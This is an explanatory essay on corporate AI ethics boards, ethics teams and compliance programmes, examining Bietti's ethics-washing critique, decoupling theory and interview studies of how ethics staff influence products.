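# Internal AI Ethics Boards and Compliance-Driven Ethics Programmes: Why They Tend Toward Rhetoric Rather Than Substance

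## What are internal AI ethics boards, ethics teams and compliance programmes?

Internal AI ethics bodies are boards, committees, teams and officers that a company sets up and pays to review the ethics of its own AI work. A typical one reads the plans for a new product, asks whom it might harm, and proposes changes before the product goes on sale. Some consist only of employees, while others include outside professors, lawyers or campaigners but still count as internal because the company chooses their members and funds their work.

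Most internal ethics boards and teams sit beside or inside a compliance programme, which is the set of policies, training, reviews and reporting lines a company uses to try to meet its legal duties and show that it does. A compliance programme deals mainly with company risk, meaning the expected legal, financial or reputational harm to the company. An ethics body should also consider harm to everyone else. The same people often do both jobs, and the legal scholar Elettra Bietti argues that ethics bodies, too, exist largely to protect the company. Much of the dispute over this claim is about who appoints these bodies, who pays them and who makes the final decisions.

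Shareholders own a company, a board of directors oversees it on their behalf, and a chief executive and other senior executives run it day to day. Below them, product teams build things to sell, and their managers are responsible for deadlines and revenue. Despite its name, an "ethics board" usually has none of the legal powers of a board of directors.

Few companies have a dedicated AI ethics committee. *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), a report by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, examined the public disclosures of 2,972 companies. It found that 40 per cent reported board- or committee-level oversight of AI and 31 per cent reported a team or other resource for governing it, but only 3.8 per cent reported an AI ethics committee. The best-documented examples are at large technology companies.

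### Why companies created them

Many of the well-known bodies date from 2018 and 2019, after a run of public scandals. In March 2018 newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Weeks later thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense, and Google published AI principles that June. The German business-software company SAP announced its own principles and an outside panel of experts in September, according to TDWI's *SAP Creates Ethics Advisory Panel for AI* (2018). IBM gave its AI Ethics Board a mandate in 2019, when, as IBM points out, few rules dealt specifically with AI and the European Union was two years away from proposing its AI Act. Companies therefore faced angry employees, customers and journalists with little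 AI law to cite, and a committee was a quick and visible response. Their motives can't be inferred from the timing, because companies that wanted to behave better and companies that wanted to head off regulation would both have set up committees.

### Five arrangements

The table gives the usual pattern. Individual companies depart from it, and large ones often run several of these arrangements at once.

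| Arrangement | Who appoints it | Who pays | Reports to | Advises or decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of employees | Senior executives | The company, through members' ordinary salaries | A group of top executives | Often decides single cases, subject to those executives |
| Permanent team | Managers, who hire its staff | The company, from a yearly budget | A senior executive | Sets conditions for a product; rarely has the last word |
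| Single ethics officer | The chief executive or another executive | The company | The executive who made the appointment | Advises |
| Advisory board of outsiders | The company | The company, in fees or expenses; some members serve unpaid | Executives or an employee committee | Advises, with rare exceptions |
| Compliance department that has taken on AI | Senior management | The company | The chief lawyer or compliance officer, sometimes also the board of directors | Decides whether a legal rule applies; advises on the rest |

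A committee is made up of people who have other jobs. IBM's global AI ethics leader and its chief privacy and trust officer co-chair its board, since renamed the Responsible Technology Board, and a group of the company's most senior leaders oversees it. SAP lists eleven members of its Global AI Ethics Steering Committee, including the heads of data protection, sustainability and government affairs, the chief risk officer, the global head of AI, and the chief revenue officer for SAP's AI business. None of them has "ethics" in their job title. Such a committee is senior enough to get things done, but some of its members earn their living from the products it reviews.

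A permanent team consists of ethics workers, people whose job is to bring ethical concerns into a company's products. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team, for example, works on the company's riskiest projects. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), its members come from engineering, cybersecurity, law, public policy and the social sciences, and a panel of colleagues from elsewhere in the company adds expertise in human rights and privacy. Unlike a committee, a permanent team has time to follow a project for months.

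A single officer may lead an ethics team, as Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, does. In a smaller company, the officer may work alone, with whatever authority an executive grants.

Outside advisers' careers don't depend on the company, since nobody there can block their promotion, but they also see less of what happens inside it. Axon, which makes police equipment, held two official meetings a year with its former ethics board and paid members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. SAP's panel has discussed whether users of generative AI tools give real consent and how wrong information could harm them. SAP says the panel has also discussed legal liability and the risk to SAP itself.

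In the last arrangement, an existing department takes on AI ethics and no separate ethics body is created. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that, among companies with some team or resource for AI governance, 11 per cent named their data protection officer, the person who oversees compliance with privacy law, more than named any other role. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes some technology and consulting firms where a central AI governance team chooses which AI projects to pursue, staffs them and ensures that they comply with regulation. Such a team polices its own choices, but it is also involved early, when an idea is easier to drop. Practitioners in the same study who compared several AI ideas side by side rejected some of them mainly on ethical grounds.

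### What a company can ask of an ethics board

The fullest account of the possible duties comes from Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, a guide to the choices a company faces when it sets one up. They are concerned with harm to large groups of people, and set aside losses to the company. A board, they suggest, could take on any of six responsibilities:

- advise the board of directors, for example on research priorities, commercial strategy or a partnership with the military;
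- oversee the release of AI models and the publication of research;
- support risk assessments, by pointing out missing hazards, trying to defeat a safety filter or commissioning an outside audit;
- review how the company manages risk in general, a job that usually belongs to internal audit, the department that checks a company's own controls;
- interpret the company's ethical principles, which are often too vague to apply without help;
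- act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

Each of these possible roles helps only under certain conditions. Advice to directors reduces risk only if the directors care about it, since the ethics board can seldom force them to act. Help with risk assessments can backfire if other teams then do their own checks less thoroughly. Interpreting principles achieves little where the principles are mainly a public-relations tool. This is known as ethics washing, which means using ethical language or structures to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Schuett and colleagues think a whistleblowing role is very promising, but warn that a board could easily make things worse.

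How well a board can do any of this depends heavily on whether it sits inside the company. Internal boards get information more easily, because their members know whom to ask and understand how the company works. But senior management can disband them at will. Their members have little protection if they recommend something unwelcome, so they find it hard to argue openly against a profitable plan. Internal boards also cannot enforce their decisions, so they depend on good relations with the managers they review.

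An external board, in this comparison, is legally separate from the company and deals with it through a contract. It is more independent than an internal board, and the contract can oblige the company to follow its decisions. A company that breaks the contract may have to pay for the breach, but the board cannot force it to comply. External boards also wait longer for information, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept one, because it would reduce their power. In 2023 the researchers knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn decisions about what stays on Facebook and Instagram.

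Members of an external advisory panel learn only what the company chooses to tell them, and the company can ignore their advice unless a contract gives that advice some force. They can still put pressure on the company by resigning in public, which is rarely a realistic option for employees.

### One product, from intake to escalation

Suppose a software company wants to sell employers a tool that predicts which call-centre workers will resign within three months. The procedure in this hypothetical case resembles the ones that Microsoft and SAP describe.

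The review begins with intake, when the product manager fills in a form. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions, and software then sends them to the requirements for their project's level of risk; nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through pre-release review between July 2025 and June 2026, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). SAP requires an impact assessment at the start of development for every AI project, according to the *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz and Welsch, 2023), which the company updated in May 2026. The fictional manager writes that the tool "supports staff retention", and sales staff have already promised a customer a trial. So people outside the ethics body have decided to build the tool, and one of them has decided how to describe it.

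The next step is the risk rating. SAP sorts projects into "red line" (prohibited), high-risk and standard cases. A project is high-risk if, among other things, it processes personal data, makes automated decisions, or belongs to a sensitive field such as healthcare or human resources. The call-centre tool meets two of these criteria. Microsoft's nearest equivalent is the "Sensitive Use", a system whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The company reviewed more than 450 of these in the same twelve months. Microsoft explains in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that it also has "restricted uses" and that its Office of Responsible AI writes the definitions. Ethics staff have more control over the rating than over any other step, if the answers on the form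 are accurate.

The product team then documents what data the tool learned from, how well it performs, and how it complies with company policy. Every review in SAP's *Fairness, Transparency, and Human Involvement* includes declarations of this kind. The reviewers therefore start with an account written by the people whose work they are judging. They can ask for more, and some companies test independently. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. In the fictional case, the reviewers ask for results broken down by sex and find that the tool flags women back from parental leave twice as often as other workers.

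They ask the team to retrain the model without leave records and to show employers forecasts for whole departments instead of named workers. Retraining takes two weeks, but the second change removes the feature the customer wanted.

Reviewers do get products changed. Microsoft's Smart Impression tool drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. To meet requirements from the Sensitive Uses team, the developers left the feature off by default and prevented drafts from entering a patient's record without the radiologist's approval. This is Microsoft's own account, and a hospital buying the product would probably welcome these changes.

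Someone must now sign off, which means accepting whatever risk remains. Companies can be unclear about who does this. Descriptions of SAP's steering committee give it very different powers. In one, it "recommends" what further action a high-risk project needs. In an SAP training course, it "approves" such projects, and reviewers may stop them. When Microsoft deploys an AI application from another developer, the team responsible records the remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead. At the fictional company, the head of the product division, who is outside the ethics body, signs off. This executive accepts the first change and refuses the second.

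The reviewers could give way, but they escalate the dispute to a committee of executives that includes the head of sales. After hearing both sides, the committee allows the company to sell forecasts about named workers wherever the law permits. The ethics body therefore gives its view but doesn't make the decision. Senior business leaders also hold the top positions in real governance structures. Microsoft's Responsible AI Council brings together vice presidents from engineering, sales and other functions under the company's president and its chief technology officer. Responsible AI leaders also report regularly to a committee of the board of directors. Lombana Diaz and Welsch describe a procedure at SAP in which an employee who suspects a breach of the ethics policy goes to management first, and to the AI Ethics Office if concerns remain.

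### Decoupling and substance

A company can have all these forms and committees and still sell exactly what it would have sold without them. Organisational sociologists call this decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policies and its practice. A temporary gap does not count, because any new policy takes time to reach the people who must apply it.

The company survey offers limited evidence of such a gap. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 40 per cent of companies report high-level oversight of AI, but 12.4 per cent report a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, and 2.7 per cent report a formal register of their AI models. About 72 per cent report no impact assessment of any kind. These figures come from public disclosures, so they understate the work of companies that review their products carefully but publish nothing about it, and overstate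 the work of companies that publish good procedures but ignore them.

Substance matters more. It is the degree to which a body's findings change what the company does, especially when the company has to give something up. The number of reviews, such as the 1,900 or more submissions that Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team has processed since 2019, is a measure of activity. Judging substance would require knowing how many of those projects the company altered, delayed or dropped, and what it gave up by doing so. The reviewers of the call-centre tool won one of the two changes they sought, but not the one that affected what the customer was paying for.

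## Why might a company's own ethics work be unable to restrain the company?

The reviewers of the call-centre tool lost the one dispute in which winning would have cost their company a sale. Elettra Bietti thinks that companies set up their ethics work in a way that makes such defeats likely, however able or sincere the staff are. Bietti makes this argument in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2021), an article in *Technology Ethics in Action*, a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*. The argument has two conclusions and four premises, which concern purpose, internal limits, management endorsement and funding.

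### Four premises and two conclusions

Bietti writes that companies "frequently" adopt internal AI ethics practices for compliance, to pre-empt reputational and financial risk. She cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley ethics staff by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Microsoft have themselves told the US securities regulator that products seen as unethical could hurt their reputations and finances, as Green (2021) notes in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, the introduction to the same special issue. Ethics work done to protect the company can still be useful, but it may miss harms that pose little risk to the company. Similarly, a fire inspector hired only to lower a factory's insurance bill still makes the factory safer, but may not report a hazard that the insurer ignores.

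The limits on internal ethics work are partly formal. Apple forbade its in-house philosopher, Joshua Cohen, to appear in public, and Microsoft's ethics board did not disclose the reasons for its decisions. Bietti also cites the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell from Google, which she describes as firings over controversial research papers and their push for a more socially minded AI agenda. The narrow scope of the work matters most to her argument. Ethics staff can advise on policies and product launches within the existing business model, but they can hardly campaign for strict limits on data collection, a ban on AI in policing or credit scoring, or antitrust action against their own employer.

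An internal ethics recommendation takes effect only if senior managers accept it, because the company makes the final decision on its own AI policy. Bietti illustrates this with IBM, which announced in June 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon and Microsoft made similar announcements soon afterwards. IBM already had an ethics board, but Bietti attributes the decision to political pressure after the death of George Floyd, not to IBM's internal ethics process. The timing supports her view but doesn't rule out that both contributed. IBM's staff may have argued for withdrawal for months and succeeded only when the protests made it easy for executives to agree.

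The last premise is that the company funds its own ethics work. It can stop paying, and staff know this. Bietti says little about budgets inside companies. She mostly discusses money in outside research and conferences, where companies can favour the people and ideas that suit them.

Bietti concludes from this dependence on the company that corporate ethics cannot deal properly with "serious cases" of wrongdoing by the company. She also thinks that it cannot change society at large. The second conclusion is much easier to accept, because the changes she has in mind include different business models, new laws and less structural inequality, which few people would expect a department of a profitable company to bring about. It is also a weaker criticism, since an ethics body could prevent a good deal of harm without changing society.

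The conclusion about misconduct is more damaging, because companies say their compliance programmes can stop misconduct. Bietti doesn't define "serious" misconduct, but the argument works best for unlawful or gravely harmful conduct that senior managers chose, tolerated or profit from. In such cases the ethics body needs the endorsement of the people whose conduct is in question. The argument works less well when a junior team cuts corners, since senior managers may be glad to hear about it.

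### Why good boards worry Bietti too

Besides the lack of good effects, Bietti has a moral objection to the reasoning itself. Suppose an ethics team finds that a facial recognition system recognises white people more accurately than black people. The team may recommend a technical correction, but it should also ask whether the police ought to use the system at all, because a more accurate system can still do harm when they use it. If the company excludes that question, the team's moral inquiry loses much of its value, even if every member is sincere. Bietti sets motives aside here and accepts that many people join these bodies hoping to do good.

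Bietti's remaining objection applies even to bodies that do some good. She grants that Axon's ethics board and Meta's Oversight Board address real issues and could have positive effects. She also accepts that some companies sincerely try to keep their ethics work independent, and that self-regulation can be welcome where public regulation would be ineffective. But she worries that the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts may make courts and legislators less inclined to intervene, while the company goes on designing the algorithm that decides what users see. A respectable board can thus act as what she calls a "legitimacy buffer" for objectionable conduct.

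This objection is hard to test because it treats every board as a façade, and a useful board as a more convincing one, so no record of good work could count in a board's favour. Testing it would require evidence that regulators, journalists or customers became less vigilant because a board existed. Bietti offers little such evidence, and one of her own examples suggests the opposite. Because Google employed well-known critics, its treatment of them was newsworthy, and Gebru's departure caused a public outcry and led other employees to quit.

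### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Much of Bietti's article defends moral philosophy. Some critics respond to ethics washing by dismissing ethics altogether, which she calls ethics bashing. She mentions the human rights expert Philip Alston, who joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics".

Bietti finds three mistakes in ethics bashing. Some critics treat law and ethics as alternatives, and ask which AI problems society can leave to ethics and which need enforceable rules. But people make moral choices when they write and interpret laws, and moral reasoning may show that a law is necessary. Other critics confuse moral inquiry with the self-interested politics of corporate ethics boards. A third group contrasts narrow "ethics" with broad "justice", although any serious ethics has to deal with inequality and exploitation.

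Bietti defends philosophy by arguing that critics of corporate ethics already make moral arguments and could make them better. Her main example is surveillance. A person might object that it discourages people from developing freely, that it causes harms such as discrimination, or that it denies people equal respect. Someone with the first objection might accept data collection that helps people find worthwhile work. Someone with the second would look for ways to reduce the harm, and someone with the third might want a complete ban. Careful argument shows which objection a person holds and which policy follows from it. A company whose business depends on personal data can employ a philosopher who reaches the second position without threatening that business, but a complete ban would end it. Bietti therefore criticises corporate ethics in the name of moral philosophy, and wants policy change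 to begin mainly outside companies, with bodies that get most of their money from other sources.

Green largely agrees, but warns that people who defend ethics as a form of inquiry may lend respectability to the superficial corporate version, and that people who give up the word lose a tool they need for their own criticism.

The word "ethics" may be losing its importance. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 (3.8 per cent) contained "ethics" or a related word. The 2024 articles used "ethics" and its variants seven times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. Word counts can't show how a company behaves, but they show that a critique aimed only at "ethics" would miss much of what AI companies now promise. Bietti's premises apply equally well to a safety team,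 since they concern who sets it up, pays for it and can overrule it.

### How companies absorb their critics

Green explains that ethics came to serve companies through co-optation, a wider pattern in which an institution adopts parts of its critics' message, and often wins their support, without acting on their main demands or giving them any power to decide. Activists, journalists and scholars had attacked technology companies over surveillance, discrimination and military work. The companies responded with principles, toolkits and ethics teams, which address a milder version of those complaints.

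Two features make a movement easy for a company to absorb in this way. One is internal division, because the company can increase the influence of the factions willing to work with it by funding them. The other is a demand that a product can seem to satisfy. For example, a company can respond to concerns about bias by selling or installing software that measures it, but changing who owns the data would take more than a product. Green thinks that criticism of technology has both features.

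Green compares this with the conference that biologists held at Asilomar, California, in the 1970s, when they feared that the public would demand a say in genetic engineering. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and participants treated the rest as a technical problem that only biologists could solve. Green sees the same pattern in the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had the task of drafting "red lines" that AI should never cross, and says that industry representatives had them removed. Metzinger was a party to the dispute, and the group advised a public authority, so the case is weak evidence of how a company treats its own staff. It does show that a group can produce a long document on ethics that leaves out the most important question.

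Ethics staff look for practices that their company has not yet adopted but could, according to the ethnography that Bietti also uses. Green interprets this as a search for reforms that require little change from the company. A more charitable interpretation is that ethics staff start with what is achievable, as any reformer with limited influence would. That interpretation is right if they use small successes to win larger ones. Green points to Google, which withdrew from Project Maven and published its AI principles, but several years later began aggressively pursuing new Defense Department contracts.

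### Decoupling without bad faith

An older sociological theory can explain why a company's ethics work fails to restrain it without assuming that any executive is cynical. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations have so many departments and procedures that have little to do with their daily work. They argued that society comes to regard certain offices, professions and programmes as signs of a properly run organisation. They call these beliefs "myths" because people assume the structures are valuable without checking their results.

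An organisation that lacks the expected structures looks negligent, so it pays more for insurance, faces greater legal liability and loses support. For example, an employer needs "No Smoking" signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. Organisations therefore adopt these structures, but general rules fit particular jobs badly, and following them takes time and money. An AI company would face this conflict if it had promised to assess every product's effects on society and a competitor was about to launch first.

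When an ethics rule conflicts with a company's daily work, the company could openly reject the rule, admit that its procedure doesn't work, or promise to reform it. Each option damages the reputation that the procedure was meant to protect. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations more often keep the formal structure but let daily work depart from it, which they call decoupling. Goals become vague, inspection becomes ceremonial, and data about results disappear. They write that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Counting ethics reviews without recording their results fits the same pattern.

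None of this requires anyone to lie. Staff assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and trustees and government agencies accept the organisation's account at face value. Meyer and Rowan say that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent" and that committed staff often make things work informally. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations are good or bad for society.

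Their article is theoretical, with examples mainly from schools, hospitals and government, and it ends with ideas for others to test. They expected decoupling to be weaker where customers can inspect what they buy. Customers can try out a technology company's products, but they can't easily inspect how carefully the company weighed the harm to third parties, so an ethics body is one of the places in such a company where decoupling is most likely.

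*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) refines the idea for AI companies by separating a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which staff follow the policy but it does little for the outcome. A company with the second problem could pass an audit of its review procedure and still release harmful products. The theory also allows for companies to improve. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) points out that insiders can narrow the gap between policy and practice by acting on the company's symbolic commitments.

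Recent accounts also explain the problem without assuming bad faith. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, describe people whose ethical commitments are often genuine but whose institutions narrow or postpone them. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses "ethics suppression" for oversight that still formally exists but loses its authority as competition speeds up. Frimpong relies on public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which are weak evidence of how these companies make decisions in private. If these accounts are right, replacing insincere managers with sincere ones would not be enough to solve the problem. The accounts also suggest that ethics washing is better judged by what companies do than by guesses about their motives. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) distinguishes ethics washing from genuine ethical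 action by the failure to turn principles into regular practice.

### Lawyers and auditors depend on the company too

An ethics team's dependence on its company doesn't mean that it will fail to restrain the company. In-house lawyers and internal auditors also work for the company, which sets their salaries and can dismiss them. Yet executives regularly drop plans that lawyers tell them are illegal. If Bietti's premises were enough to prove her conclusion, they would also prove that in-house lawyers and auditors are useless.

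Lawyers have support from outside the company. A court can punish an executive who ignores them, and a lawyer who assists a fraud can lose the right to practise. In the United States, lawyers for listed companies also have a legal duty to report evidence of serious wrongdoing to the company's officers and, if necessary, to its board. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced this rule after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Internal auditors can usually report directly to a committee of the board, not only to the managers they examine.

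Even so, the record of company lawyers gives Bietti some support. Enron's lawyers learned that transactions they had authorised could endanger the company, made a limited investigation and wrongly advised that no further inquiry was necessary, according to The Regulatory Review's *Erroneous Legal Advice as a Corporate Asset*. The SEC has done little to enforce the reporting rule that followed. *Can GCs Perform a Compliance Role and Act as Strategic Advisors?* (Friedman, 2016) reports on a study by Nejat Seyhun and Burcu Avci of 131 securities-fraud settlements between 1996 and 2014. They concluded that general counsels, the heads of companies' legal departments, are not effective in a compliance role. But a sample of fraud settlements leaves out every fraud that a lawyer prevented. *Corporate general counsel and financial reporting quality* instead examines whether the general counsel is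 among the company's five best-paid officers. Its results suggest that high pay draws general counsels away from their role as gatekeepers to some extent, and therefore that some are more dependent on the company than others.

The clearest evidence that the arrangement matters comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to hire and pay outside auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a separate agency re-measure a random sample of their readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied the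 auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. The new arrangement made such false reports 80 per cent less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once. The result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' reports from the two groups of plants, so the improvement can't have come from using better auditors. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of punishment by the regulator.

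This supports Bietti's suspicion of anyone the company chooses and pays, and it also shows that the problem has a remedy. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so their study doesn't show which of them worked. An AI company also can't simply copy the remedy, because these were outside auditors measuring something that another laboratory could measure again. A second team could check narrow claims about a product, such as how often it makes errors about women, but it couldn't check in the same way whether the product is "fair".

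Bietti's conclusion about misconduct therefore needs four further premises. The harm must be one that would cost the company little, since managers will listen to a warning about a ruinous lawsuit. There must be nobody outside the management chain who can hear the objection and act on it. The ethics workers must have no licence, legal duty or job protection that strengthens them in a dispute. And it must be hard for an outsider to prove that the company ignored sound advice. If all four premises hold, an ethics body that depends on the company can do little except try to persuade it. The argument is weaker where a law bans the practice or where the body reports to independent directors.

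### Four predictions

If the argument is sound, four predictions about how companies behave should hold, whatever their executives intend. Each describes a tendency, so refuting one would take a pattern of contrary cases.

An ethics body that exists to protect the company should spend more time on products that could bring fines, lawsuits or bad headlines than on products that do equal harm to people who can't sue and whom journalists rarely notice. The best tests of this prediction are cases where the risk to the company and the harm to people differ. A faulty medical product is a weak test because it endangers both patients and the company. Evidence that reviewers regularly gave close attention to lawful, unnoticed products that hurt people with no power over the company would count against the prediction.

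Managers can be expected to overrule ethics advice that is expensive to follow. They will accept a warning label or a two-week delay more readily than the loss of a major customer. A series of cases in which a company gave up substantial revenue on its ethics body's advice, before any outside pressure, would be evidence against this. A low rate of overruling would not be enough, because reviewers who expect to lose may stop asking for expensive changes. An investigator would therefore need to know what the reviewers considered recommending as well as what they recommended.

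If this explanation is right, companies will cut ethics teams when the teams obstruct profitable plans or when money is short. A company in financial trouble dismisses people across departments, so the prediction about money would fail if ethics teams were cut no more heavily than legal or marketing departments in the same round. The prediction about obstruction would fail if teams commonly kept their budgets and leaders after blocking an important product. Reorganisations are harder to judge. Moving ethics workers into product teams may weaken them or bring them closer to decisions, and only their later influence on products would show which.

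If a company's own ethics work cannot restrain it, misconduct by senior managers should come to light mainly through outsiders, such as journalists, regulators, courts and researchers. An employee who leaks documents to a newspaper also fits this prediction, because that person has bypassed the internal channel. Cases in which an ethics body identified wrongdoing by top executives, took it to the directors and got it stopped would count against the prediction. Such cases are hard to find even if they exist, because a company that settles a scandal privately has every reason to keep it private. A search of public scandals will therefore overstate how often ethics bodies fail. The best evidence would come from proceedings that can force a company to disclose its files, such as court cases and official investigations.

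## What gets reviewed when ethics is justified as compliance and risk control?

An ethics worker who wants to change a product has to give its managers a reason. If managers respond mainly to risks to the company, the first of the four predictions should hold, and harms that threaten other people but not the company should get less attention.

Two interview studies, one published in 2019 and the other based on interviews from 2023, describe how this happens. Both are now historical evidence, because companies have since hired more specialists and the European Union has adopted its AI Act. Later research revises parts of both accounts but supports their main finding about which arguments managers accept.

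### Ethics that "can save you a lot of money"

For *Owning Ethics*, the ethnography Bietti cites, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at their companies or had made it a personal mission. The researchers also attended meetings of ethics staff and drew on their earlier fieldwork in the industry. All the interviewees worked, or had worked, for companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or large office in California.

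One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but "can save you a lot of money". Investors press young technology companies to grow quickly, so many become very large before they develop mature procedures. They tend to take up ethics once they are confident of surviving, and by then they discuss it as a way to avoid losses. Another interviewee had watched responsibility for ethics move from engineering managers, who acted for ethical reasons, to directors, senior executives and company lawyers, who also cared about ethics but out of "a care for the company".

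Metcalf and colleagues trace the narrowing to three common Silicon Valley beliefs, which they call "logics". One, meritocracy, is the belief that the most capable people rise to the top and can handle any problem. It makes engineers the judges of whether a feared harm is realistic, and makes it easy to ignore legislators who get technical details wrong. It also leads companies to favour codes, checklists and training that rely on each engineer's judgement, which lets them blame an individual when something goes wrong.

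Technological solutionism treats an ethical problem as a defect that technology can fix. A management consultant told the researchers that a company with good data, properly checked for fairness, would not have "an issue with the AI". But Moss pointed out at a seminar, reported in Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), that many of the most stubborn social harms come from products that work exactly as intended. In the call-centre case, an employer could use a correct forecast to deny someone a promotion.

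Market fundamentalism is the belief that ideas should be judged by how well they do in the market. Ethics staff working under this belief look for measures that don't reduce profits. One research leader said that if a review is an obstacle and adds no value, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". An executive worried that a company would be at a disadvantage if it followed rules that didn't yet exist.

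One of the two pitfalls the study warns of is "normalizing ethical mishaps". Senior leaders estimate the legal, financial and reputational damage a risk could cause and decide how much of it the company can accept. The researchers compare this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which NASA's engineers and managers followed their risk procedures conscientiously and gradually came to regard warning signs as normal. NASA had a clear idea of what it could not tolerate, such as loss of life, while technology companies had no such formal limit. If a company judges each risk separately by the damage it might do to the company, nobody has to add up the harm to everyone else.

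The researchers call the other pitfall "blinkered isomorphism". Sociologists use "isomorphism" to mean the tendency of organisations in the same field to become alike. Technology companies learn from each other's public scandals, but they rarely discuss products they chose not to launch, or biases they found in their own systems before outsiders did. So they prepare for the same kinds of scandal and overlook the same everyday harms. The seventeen interviews can show how ethics staff understood their position in 2019, but not how often the three beliefs determined what happened to a product.

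### Which problems get priority

*Minimum Viable Ethics*, by Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Jonathan Mayer, comes closer to decisions about products. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics or had done so within the previous three years. They came from eight companies, and half worked in social media and half in business software. Most were engineers, product managers or researchers. The study excluded lawyers and policy staff to focus on the people closest to the products.

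The interviewed ethics workers had many more possible problems than they had time for. They prioritised products and models that affected large numbers of users, problems that were easy to fix, and crises. Each choice made sense for a small team with little power. Correcting one widely used model can improve many products at once, and an easy fix in a minor product lets the team test a new method at low risk. A crisis shows executives why they need an ethics team. Many interviewees also took advice from legal and policy colleagues about which risks could cause trouble with regulators.

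None of these criteria measures how badly a problem hurts the people it affects. Some teams had written frameworks for ranking systems by the worst harm they could do, but they still had to negotiate with product teams over what to fix. Several interviewees said they ended up focusing on the clearest risks and those most likely to damage the company's reputation or legal position. People working on generative AI at different companies said their companies already knew about some of the faults that dominated the news after a release, but hadn't made fixing them a priority. Better detection would not have prevented those faults from reaching the public.

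### Measuring a problem is easier than fixing it

An ethics team can add a fairness score to the system engineers use to compare two versions of a feature without the product team having to give anything up. Fixing an unfair feature, however, may delay the launch, remove something customers like or reduce the time people spend on the product. The product team is responsible for all three, and it usually has the final say. One interviewee, whose team had managed to add such a score to the company's testing system, said that getting it included was one thing, but "having people take action on it is another".

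An applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures joined a major launch three months before release and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think".

Product teams did make concessions. In one dispute over a generative AI product, ethics staff wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people could misuse them. The product team saw this function as an important selling point, so it kept it and accepted the stricter recommendations for other parts of the system. In other cases, companies chose quick fixes that didn't address the cause. Before public demonstrations of its new products, one company blocked a list of terms across all its systems, which broke some of those systems.

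Many interviewees had little idea what product teams did with their measurements. Some thought this was right, because they saw their job as providing information and believed that product managers should weigh the trade-offs. That division of labour is reasonable if the managers give proper weight to people outside the company. But the managers' own targets are for things like revenue, market share and delivery dates, and an ethics worker who accepts the arrangement has no reason to escalate concerns.

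### The arguments that work

Legal arguments worked best. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer declares a change legally required, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". A law turns a speculative harm into a definite cost imposed by a known authority. Privacy and civil rights law had already led some companies to set up well-funded teams to document their models or make ad delivery fairer.

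The next best argument was product quality. Ethics staff told product teams that a chatbot that invents facts or produces abuse is a bad product, and that customers will avoid it. Some used this argument to avoid a moral one they expected to lose, but others believed ethics and quality were largely the same thing. The argument is easiest to make when engineers would benefit from the work anyway. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a later study of compliance tasks, found that logging a system's activity fitted developers' priorities well, while writing technical documentation was an extra burden.

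Crises also gave ethics staff more influence for a while. During elections or public unrest, or after bad press, they could insist on changes that product teams would normally resist. Some of these changes lasted. For example, an engineer's method for identifying sensitive content in high-risk periods grew into a broader project.

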